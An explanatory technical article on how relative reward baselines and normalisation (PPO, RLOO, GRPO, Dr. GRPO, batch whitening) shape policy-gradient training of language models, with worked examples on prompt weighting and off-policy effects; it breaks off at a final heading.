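# Relative and absolute rewards in training language models, and the behaviour each teaches

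## What is a reward signal, and what makes it relative?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text and, in most cases, to imitate demonstrations of good answers. The score, called the reward signal, is a single number for each response, higher for better ones. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

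Before updating the model, most current methods compare a response's score with the average score of other answers to the same question, a prediction of the score, or the statistics of a whole batch. A score is absolute when it depends only on the response being scored. The training signal becomes relative when it also depends on the scores of other responses, so the same answer with the same score can change the model a lot in one setting and barely at all in another.

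### From a score to an update

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$.

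A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The trainer samples one or more responses to each from the current policy, scores them all, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The next step samples new responses from the updated policy, and a run may contain thousands of steps. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) describe repeated answers to the same prompt as measurements of how uncertain the model currently is about that prompt.

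The scores come from one of two kinds of judge. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, draws the line between a program and a learned judge. The program gives a *verifiable reward*. It compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against its tests, and usually returns 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Where no program can decide, as with tone or helpfulness, developers train a *reward model*. People or other models look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a network $r$ learns to score the preferred response $y_+$ above the rejected one $y_-$ by minimising

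$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores stands for even odds, a gap of 2 for an 88 per cent chance that the judge prefers the first response. Only the gap enters the formula.

Whatever the source of the score, the update has the same shape, the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right].$$

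$J$ is the average reward that the policy earns, and $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to increase it. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. The *advantage*, $A(x,y)$, is a number that multiplies that direction. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it, and its size scales the response's contribution to the update. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and the policy's own responses, and the trainer estimates it from the current batch.

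In the simplest version, the advantage is just the reward. This works on average but is very noisy. Suppose a reward model gives 8.1 to one response and 7.9 to another. Both numbers are positive, so the update pushes up the probability of both responses with almost equal force, and it takes a great many samples for the small difference between them to have a visible effect. Subtracting 8 from each reward leaves +0.1 and −0.1, so the update now makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. The number subtracted is called the *baseline*. It reduces the noise and doesn't change the average update, as long as it doesn't depend on the response being evaluated.

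Subtracting a baseline to make rewards relative dates back to REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm by Ronald Williams from which the current ones descend. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) spells out the acronym, which includes "offset reinforcement", meaning the reward minus a baseline. A simple baseline is a running average of all rewards so far. The newer algorithms differ mainly in what they subtract and what they do to the result.

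### PPO and its critic

For several years the standard choice was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Its baseline comes from a second network, the *critic*, which reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. With $V(s_t)$ for this prediction at token $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward at that token, the advantage is

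$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the amount by which one more token changed the expected reward. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, and $\lambda$ sets how much the sum relies on the critic's later predictions rather than the reward actually received. When both are 1, the advantage equals the reward from that point onward minus the critic's prediction of it. A response has a positive advantage when it does better than the critic predicted, and the advantage can differ from token to token.

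PPO also limits how far a single batch can move the model. Sampling uses a lot of compute, so trainers often take several gradient steps on the same samples, and after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated them. PPO therefore computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and *clips* it between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, typically with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If a token's old probability was 0.50 and its advantage is positive, the update stops pushing the probability up once it passes 0.60. If the advantage is negative, the update stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.40. If the probability has moved in the opposite direction from the one the advantage favours, clipping does not weaken the correction.

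How much clipping matters depends on the setting. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. They measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint. In language models, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and that switching it off made no meaningful difference. They attribute this to a pretrained model starting with good parameters and changing slowly, whereas a robot controller starts with random ones.

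A different restraint, the *KL penalty*, ties the policy to a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart.) In its common form the trainer replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

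*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang et al., 2024) uses $\beta = 0.05$, so a response loses one point of reward when its log-probability is 20 higher than under the reference model. The KL penalty compares the policy with its starting point throughout training, whereas clipping compares it with the policy from a few steps earlier.

The penalty is needed mostly when a reward model does the scoring. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves away from such text can get high scores for bad answers. A program that checks answers does not lose accuracy in this way, so the penalty can be dropped. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics,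 also omits it.

### Comparing answers with one another

PPO's critic takes a lot of memory and compute. It is typically about as large as the policy, and a full setup may hold four models in memory: policy, reference, reward model and critic. The critic is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the judge usually scores only the finished response. If the trainer already samples several responses to each prompt, it can use the scores of the other responses as a baseline, which takes less memory and compute than a critic.

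REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, does exactly this. Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed the estimator in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to language models. For a *group* of $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j,$$

its own reward minus the average of the others. RLOO treats the whole response as a single action, so every token gets the same advantage. In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues on summarisation and dialogue, even plain REINFORCE beat PPO by between 3.2 and 20.3 per cent in win rate, and RLOO outperformed PPO throughout. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) credits RLOO with keeping REINFORCE's saving in memory while reducing its variance.

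Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, arrived in the same month as that work, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It keeps PPO's clipping, drops the critic, and divides by the spread of the group:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This *group-standardised* advantage measures how many standard deviations a response's score lies above or below the average for its group, whatever units the judge used. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question and took a single update after each round of sampling, so the probability ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. They also moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss as a separate term. GRPO therefore compares responses on score alone, whereas PPO and RLOO include the penalty in the comparison. GRPO spread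 after DeepSeek used it for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

Liu and colleagues then argued that the division distorts training, and took it out. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the *group-centred* advantage

$$A_i^{\mathrm{Dr.\,GRPO}} = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

They also removed a division by response length from GRPO's loss. The remaining advantage is RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of responses in the group, because the group mean includes the response's own reward and RLOO's leave-one-out mean does not. The factor is three quarters for a group of four and almost one for a group of 64, and changing the learning rate can compensate for it in both cases.

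### Whitening

A trainer can also standardise over everything in the batch, across prompts. Programmers call this *whitening*. For a list of values $v$ with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the function that Huang and colleagues reproduce from early OpenAI code is

$$\mathrm{whiten}(v) = \frac{v - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + 10^{-8}}},$$

with an option to add $m$ back at the end. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. PPO code applies the function in two places. Optionally it whitens the rewards and restores their mean; afterwards it whitens the advantages and leaves the mean out. So even a method with a critic, which never compares an answer directly with its siblings, usually ends up with advantages that depend on the rest of the batch.

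*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that has no critic and centres on batch-wide standardisation. With a single response per prompt, there is no group to compare with, so the method directly subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. It relies on a large batch for stability, because the mean and standard deviation of a batch of 1,024 or more vary little from one draw of samples to the next, while those of a group of four or eight vary a lot.

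### Two prompts, eight answers

Take two prompts with four responses each and a verifiable reward. On the easy prompt the policy gets three answers right, for rewards of (1, 1, 1, 0). On the hard prompt it gets one right, for (1, 0, 0, 0). Leaving out the KL penalty and any weighting by length, the schemes assign these advantages:

| Scheme | Easy, correct | Easy, wrong | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong |
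|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO | +0.33 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| Group-centred (Dr. GRPO) | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group-standardised (GRPO) | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Standardised over the batch | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The group-centred figures are each reward minus its group's average, which is 0.75 for the easy prompt and 0.25 for the hard one. The policy usually answers the easy prompt correctly, so a correct answer gets only +0.25, while the one wrong answer gets −0.75. On the hard prompt, where the policy usually fails, a correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. PPO would start from the same numbers if its critic were perfect, because the critic would predict 0.75 and 0.25 from the prompts alone.

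Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.433, and dividing by it gives GRPO's figures. (Bay and Yearick define the standard deviation by dividing by $G$. Code that divides by $G-1$ would give 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0.58 and 1.73.) Because the two standard deviations are equal, the division multiplies every advantage here by 2.31, and a smaller learning rate would undo it. For a third prompt with two right answers out of four, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division turns centred advantages of ±0.5 into ±1, a factor of only 2. The division thus gives the lopsided prompts extra weight relative to the evenly split one. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, such as four wrong answers out of four, all the advantages are zero with or without the division. Bay and Yearick call such a group *silent*.

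Across the whole batch, four of the eight answers are right, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Every correct answer gets +1 and every wrong one −1, whichever prompt it belongs to. The signal is still relative because these values depend on the other answers in the batch. If a second easy prompt with the same three successes replaced the hard one, the raw scores for right and wrong answers would stay the same, but the batch mean would rise to 0.75. Each correct answer would then get +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

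The same scores produce three different training signals. Centring penalises a slip on the easy prompt three times as much as a failure on the hard one, dividing by the group's spread adds a weight that varies from prompt to prompt, and standardising over the batch gives every error the same penalty. A single training step doesn't show which of these differences matter. Over thousands of steps with fresh samples, some average out or amount to a different learning rate, and others change what the finished model does.

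## Does subtracting the average score change what the model is paid to do?

Subtracting the average score does not, on average, change what the model is trained to do, as long as this baseline does not depend on the response being scored. The proof is short, but ordinary training sometimes violates its conditions.

### Why the baseline cancels

Take one prompt $x$ and a number $b$ chosen without looking at the response $y$. Subtracting $b$ from the reward removes the following quantity from the expected update:

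$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first step writes the average as a sum over all possible responses and moves $b$ outside the sum, because $b$ is the same for every response. The second replaces the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ with the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ divided by $\pi_\theta$, so the two factors of $\pi_\theta$ cancel. The third swaps the sum and the gradient. The probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

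For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and answers correctly with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.25$. Raising $\theta$ increases the log-probability of the correct answer at rate $1-p = 0.75$ and lowers that of the wrong answer at rate $p = 0.25$. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected update is $0.25 \times 0.75 \times 1 = 0.1875$. Adding 10 to both rewards gives $0.25 \times 0.75 \times 11 - 0.75 \times 0.25 \times 10$, which is also 0.1875.

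Adding 10 to every reward on a prompt therefore leaves the expected update unchanged. Scoring right and wrong answers as 1 and 0 gives the same expected update as scoring them as 0 and −1, so rewarding successes is equivalent to penalizing failures. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt affect the expected update.

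The proof assumes that each response's reward depends on that response alone. Diversity rewards also depend on the other responses in the group, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the group baseline then changes the objective. The responses must also come from the current policy, since the sum weights each one by $\pi_\theta$. Finally, $b$ must not use the response being scored, because it could not then be factored out of the sum. For example, a baseline equal to the response's own reward would make every advantage zero and stop learning.

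### The group mean and the leave-one-out mean

RLOO's baseline meets the last condition, because the trainer samples the other responses independently of the one it is scoring. The group mean does not, since it contains that response's reward. Bay and Yearick show in two lines why this is harmless. Write $b_i$ for the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards. The rewards of the whole group add up to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so

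$$r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r) = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

The factor is the same for every response in the group, so it doesn't change the expected direction of the update. If the group has only one response, the factor is zero and the model learns nothing.

Most runs don't even need a learning rate adjustment. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that AdamW, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, cancels any constant factor because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The factor does matter when the loss includes a KL penalty, because it shrinks the reward term but not the penalty. With a group of four, the penalty is a third larger relative to the reward term than it would be with RLOO's advantage.

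Subtracting the group mean also cancels a uniform shift in rewards within each group, whereas the theorem guarantees only that it cancels on average over many groups. If every reward rises by 10, so does the group mean, and each reward's difference from the mean stays the same.

### Same average, different runs

Training relies on samples of the expected update. For the earlier one-parameter policy, the table lists the update to $\theta$ from a single sampled answer under four baselines, before multiplying by the learning rate. Using a baseline of −10 is the same as adding 10 to both rewards.

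| Baseline | Update after a correct answer (1 in 4) | Update after a wrong answer (3 in 4) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | +8.25 | −2.50 | 0.1875 | 4.65 |
| 0 | +0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 (average reward) | +0.56 | +0.06 | 0.1875 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | +0.19 | +0.19 | 0.1875 | 0 |

With large positive rewards and no baseline, every sampled answer becomes more likely, including the wrong ones. Three steps out of four move the policy away from the correct answer, and the average step is right only because the fourth is so large. If the first few samples are all wrong, the correct answer becomes less likely to be sampled, and so the large correction becomes less likely too.

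This feedback can trap a policy permanently. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) studies it in *natural policy gradient*, a variant that, for simple policies, divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. With positive rewards and no baseline, there is a fixed chance that the policy settles on an inferior action. After the policy draws the same inferior action $t$ times in a row, the probability of drawing any other has shrunk exponentially in $t$, fast enough that the streak may never end. With the policy's current average reward as the baseline, and a suitable learning rate, each action's probability falls no faster than $1/t$, so the policy keeps sampling every action and reaches the best one. Mei and colleagues conclude that the baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which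 is unbounded with or without it.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, had already separated the two effects by experiment. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value produce equally noisy gradients. They compared such pairs on a bandit, a problem where the policy repeatedly picks one of a few "arms" and collects its reward. The arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy picked the best one less than 1 per cent of the time. Some of the 15 runs settled on the 0.7 arm when the baseline was half a point below the minimum-variance value. When it was half a point above, all 15 found the best arm, though convergence could be slower.

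A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the policy repeats whatever it has just done, a pattern Chung and colleagues call *committal*. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the policy moves away from its recent choices and keeps exploring. In a simpler bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1, which is equivalent to adding 1 to each reward. Over 100 runs, the share that ended on the arm with reward 0 rose from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent as the step size grew.

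The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms, with goals that gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 near the start and one that gave a reward of 1 in the farthest room. With the lowest baseline, the policy could not reach any goal. Policies trained with higher baselines got more reward and kept more *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, but they did not fully converge on the best route either.

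These test problems are tiny, and natural policy gradient makes the trap worse. Ordinary policy gradient provably escapes it in the two-armed case, although Chung and colleagues found that it can take a long time to do so. Language-model trainers also centre their rewards and average over many samples, so they are unlikely to use the setting in the table's −10 row.

Even so, the baseline determines how many responses get a positive advantage, which affects exploration in language models too. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) replaces the group mean with a quantile of the group's rewards to control entropy. When rewards are 0 or 1, only correct answers have a nonzero advantage if the baseline is 0, and only wrong answers do if it is 1. Consistent with the committal pattern, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive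 advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few continuations.

### The baseline with the least noise

The average reward is a convenient baseline, but it does not usually minimise the variance. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked on the general problem early. For the update used here, the best constant for a prompt is

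$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\rVert^2\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\rVert^2\,\big]},$$

an average reward in which responses with large gradients count for more. As Korbak's thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out, it equals the plain average if reward and squared gradient size are uncorrelated. In the one-parameter example they are strongly correlated. The correct answer is rare and has the larger gradient, so $b^*$ is 0.75, the row of the table with no noise at all.

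Chung and colleagues prove that on some three-armed bandits the minimum-variance baseline can lead natural policy gradient to the wrong arm, while a noisier baseline between the two highest rewards always leads to the right one. With the noisier baseline, drawing any arm makes the best arm more likely. The ordinary average has some of this protection. In the one-parameter example, the average reward is $p$ and the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ is $1-p$, so the average exceeds $b^*$ once the policy is right more than half the time.

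Computing $b^*$ for a language model would require a separate gradient norm for each response. In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the squared norm is proportional to the response's length, which makes $b^*$ a length-weighted average of the group's rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with this baseline and compared it with GRPO. With one attempt, accuracy was nearly the same, at 68.5 per cent against GRPO's 68.0 on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, and 50.0 against 50.2 on the 2025 one. With 16 attempts, the gap on the 2025 problems was larger, at 85.3 against 81.3. However, the two methods differ in more than the baseline, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.

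The length-weighted mean also breaks the third condition slightly. By the same algebra as before, including a response's own reward in the mean multiplies its advantage by one minus its share of the group's tokens, so longer responses lose more of their advantage. A response with a quarter of the tokens loses a quarter of its advantage, while one with a twentieth loses a twentieth. Leaving each response out of its own baseline would remove this distortion.

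### Answers from an older policy

The condition that breaks most often is the one about fresh data. Besides reusing samples, as PPO does, trainers usually sample and train in parallel, so some of the responses come from an earlier policy $\mu$. Training on them is called *off-policy*. The baseline's contribution is then

$$b\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

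which is no longer zero. The expectation is the direction that makes the current policy imitate $\mu$, as in supervised training on its answers. Lowering the baseline adds imitation, and raising it pushes the policy away from everything $\mu$ wrote, good or bad.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) analyses where this training converges when $\mu$ stays fixed and the policy can assign any probability to each response. If the baseline $V$ is below $\mu$'s average reward, training converges to a policy that is at least as good as $\mu$ and still gives a range of responses. Once $V$ reaches that average, the range suddenly collapses, typically to the single response with the largest $\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)$, which may not be the best one.

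Suppose $\mu$ gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.7, 1 and 0. If $V$ is the average reward, 0.52, multiplying each answer's probability by its reward minus $V$ gives $0.6 \times 0.18 = 0.108$ for the most common answer and $0.1 \times 0.48 = 0.048$ for the best one, so the policy ends up always giving the most common answer. At $V = 0.3$, the paper's formula gives the most common answer a probability of 89 per cent and the best one 11 per cent. This raises the policy's average reward from 0.7 to about 0.73, and the next round of sampling can still produce the best answer.

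The same threshold appeared in language models. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B on mathematics problems with rewards of +1 and −1, updating $\mu$ only every 250 steps. With the group mean as the baseline, all seven runs collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, a twentieth of the gap between the two rewards, made training stable.

This seems to be the reverse of the bandit results, where low baselines caused the trouble. The results differ because the samples come from different sources. When a policy learns from its own fresh answers, raising their probability makes them appear more often in the next batch, which raises their probability further. Answers from a fixed $\mu$ do not become more frequent as the policy changes, so imitating them pulls the policy towards a fixed target. Lowering an old answer's log-probability has no such limit, because it can keep falling long after the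 policy has stopped producing that answer.

A KL penalty changes the picture. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, start from the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x).$$

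The right-hand side is the same for every response. At the optimum, all the penalised rewards in a group are therefore equal and every centred advantage is zero, whichever policy generated the answers. This holds only if the penalty is part of the reward that the trainer compares, as in RLOO. Without a penalty, training on rewards centred on the group mean can move the policy away from the best one. Cao and colleagues also interpret the lowered baseline as a form of caution, because the added imitation keeps the policy near answers for which there are data.

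The textbook remedy multiplies each update by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, which restores the theorem for any baseline. The ratio is unusable for long responses because small changes in token probabilities compound. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 per cent more likely, the ratio is about 21,000. PPO and GRPO avoid this by using clipped per-token ratios, but these only approximate the full correction. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, find that clipping contributes much more to GRPO's stability than the ratios do.

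How much the baseline matters in practice depends on how stale the data are. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that the lowered baseline averaged 48.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO. It scored nine points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but about four points lower on each of two competition sets, AMC23 and AIME25. Hao and colleagues tested a much milder case, in which they made two updates per batch instead of one and used clipping and a small entropy bonus to stabilize training on the reused data. The stale version lost about two points of one-attempt accuracy on each AIME set but did not collapse.

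## How does dividing by the spread of scores change the weight of hard and easy prompts?

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes the training objective across prompts. Within one prompt, it multiplies every advantage by the same factor, so it does not change the direction of that prompt's update. But the factor depends on how often the policy solves the prompt, so the division changes each prompt's weight when the trainer adds the updates together.

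### From the success rate to the arcsine

Take a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, and let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. Suppose every correct response gets the advantage $a$ and every wrong one gets $b$. The probabilities of the correct responses add up to $p$ and those of the wrong ones to $1-p$, so the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = a\,\nabla_\theta p + b\,\nabla_\theta(1-p) = (a-b)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

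A prompt's weight depends only on the gap between $a$, the advantage of a correct answer, and $b$, the advantage of an incorrect one. In a large group the average reward is close to the prompt's success rate $p$, so subtracting it gives $a = 1-p$ and $b = -p$. The gap is therefore 1 on every prompt, and training follows the gradient of the average success rate.

GRPO then divides both advantages by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a reward that equals 1 with probability $p$. The update becomes

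$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

In large groups, GRPO therefore optimizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) calls this function GRPO's surrogate reward. Statisticians use it to give an estimated proportion the same sampling error whatever its true value.

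The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the weight on each unit of improvement. It is 2 at a success rate of $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$, so one extra percentage point of success counts 2.3 times as much on the hard prompt as on the evenly split one. The weight is symmetric around $p = 0.5$, so an easy prompt with a success rate of 95 per cent also gets about 4.6.

In the one-parameter policy used earlier, an evenly split prompt still produces the largest update after dividing by the spread, but by a smaller margin. Very hard and very easy prompts produce smaller updates because the success rate responds only weakly to the parameters near either extreme. Here $\nabla_\theta p$ is $p(1-p)$, so the centred update is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0475 at $p = 0.05$, a ratio of 5.3. The standardised updates are 0.5 and 0.218, a ratio of 2.3.

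### What a finite group does

Trainers commonly use groups of 8 or 16, and in groups that small the arcsine is only an approximation. Bay and Yearick give the exact update. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, with $0 < k < G$, the measured standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Write $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the correct and the wrong responses. Then

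$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

Each correct response has the advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one has $-k/(G\sigma)$, so the sums over correct and wrong responses both carry the coefficient $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$, which equals $\sigma$. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. GRPO therefore scales the contrast between right and wrong answers by $\sigma$, the spread of the group's scores. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, so it scales the contrast by $\sigma^2$.

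A group is silent, with its responses all right or all wrong, with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With $G = 8$ it is about 66 per cent at $p = 0.05$ and under 1 per cent at $p = 0.5$.

On hard prompts, dividing by the spread raises the weight, while silent groups lower it because they contribute no gradient. The average of the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is $\nabla_\theta p / (p(1-p))$, so the weight on each unit of improvement is the average of $\sigma$, counting silent groups as zero, divided by $p(1-p)$. The table compares this weight with the large-group formula. The values are the same for $p$ and $1-p$.

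| Success rate $p$ | Silent groups, $G = 8$ | GRPO's weight, very large groups | GRPO's weight, $G = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 4.59 | 2.47 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 10.05 | 2.61 |

With eight responses, a unit of improvement at a 5 per cent success rate counts only 1.33 times as much as one at 50 per cent, compared with 2.3 times under the large-group formula. The weight on the hardest prompts also can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for $G = 8$, because that is the advantage of a lone success in a group of $G$, however rare such successes are.

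Centred advantages have no such limit because silent groups do not lower their weight on average. The average of $\sigma^2$ over all groups, including silent ones, is exactly $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, so the weight is $(G-1)/G$ at every success rate. On a hard prompt most groups are silent, but the scores in mixed groups are more spread out than the prompt's true success rate implies, and this makes up the difference. GRPO divides by this larger spread and loses much of the compensation. At $p = 0.05$ the mixed groups have an average standard deviation of 0.35, compared with a true value of 0.22.

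Bay and Yearick turn this shortfall into a rule for choosing $G$. A group of $G$ responses achieves roughly $1 - 1/(8Gp(1-p))$ of the large-group update. Reaching 95 per cent of that update takes 11 responses for a prompt with a 50 per cent success rate and 69 for one with a 5 per cent success rate. The approximation is poor for small groups on very hard or very easy prompts. For example, at $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$ it gives 67 per cent, but the exact figure is 54 per cent.

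### How much weight moves on real problems

The effect on a whole dataset depends on how difficult its problems are. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how many of 64 attempts Llama-3.1-8B got right on each. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0 per cent of the problems and got all 64 right on 7.2 per cent.

They then calculated each problem's share of the total update, treating each problem as its own one-parameter policy. Without dividing by the spread of scores, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent contribute 13.9 per cent of the total. Dividing by the spread, with very large groups, raises their share to 24.7 per cent and lowers the share from problems with success rates between 40 and 60 per cent from 22.8 to 17.5 per cent.

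Silent groups are common on this collection. In a given step, 59 per cent of problems would produce no update with groups of 4, 44 per cent with groups of 8, and 17 per cent with groups of 64. Drawing groups of 8 directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 per cent, close to the formula's 44. Bay and Yearick treat the 11.2 per cent of problems with a score of 0 or 64 as silent at any group size. That probably overstates the share that is always silent, because a problem with no success in 64 attempts may still have a success rate of 1 per cent.

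They also simulated 150 steps of training on 6,000 prompts, using groups of 8 and starting difficulties drawn from Big-Math. The share of silent groups matched the formula almost perfectly and rose during the run, because mastered prompts produced silent groups. The extreme prompts supplied 17.0 per cent of the update under GRPO and 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO, a far smaller shift than the large-group calculation suggests. For the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the mean success rate reached 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

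Some of that last gap may arise simply because GRPO takes larger steps. The spread $\sigma$ is never more than one half, so at the same learning rate GRPO's update is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's on every prompt. The simulation also gives each prompt its own parameter, whereas prompts in a language model share parameters, so progress on one can help or harm another. The weights on prompts matter most when parameters are shared in this way.

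### A bias or a choice of objective?

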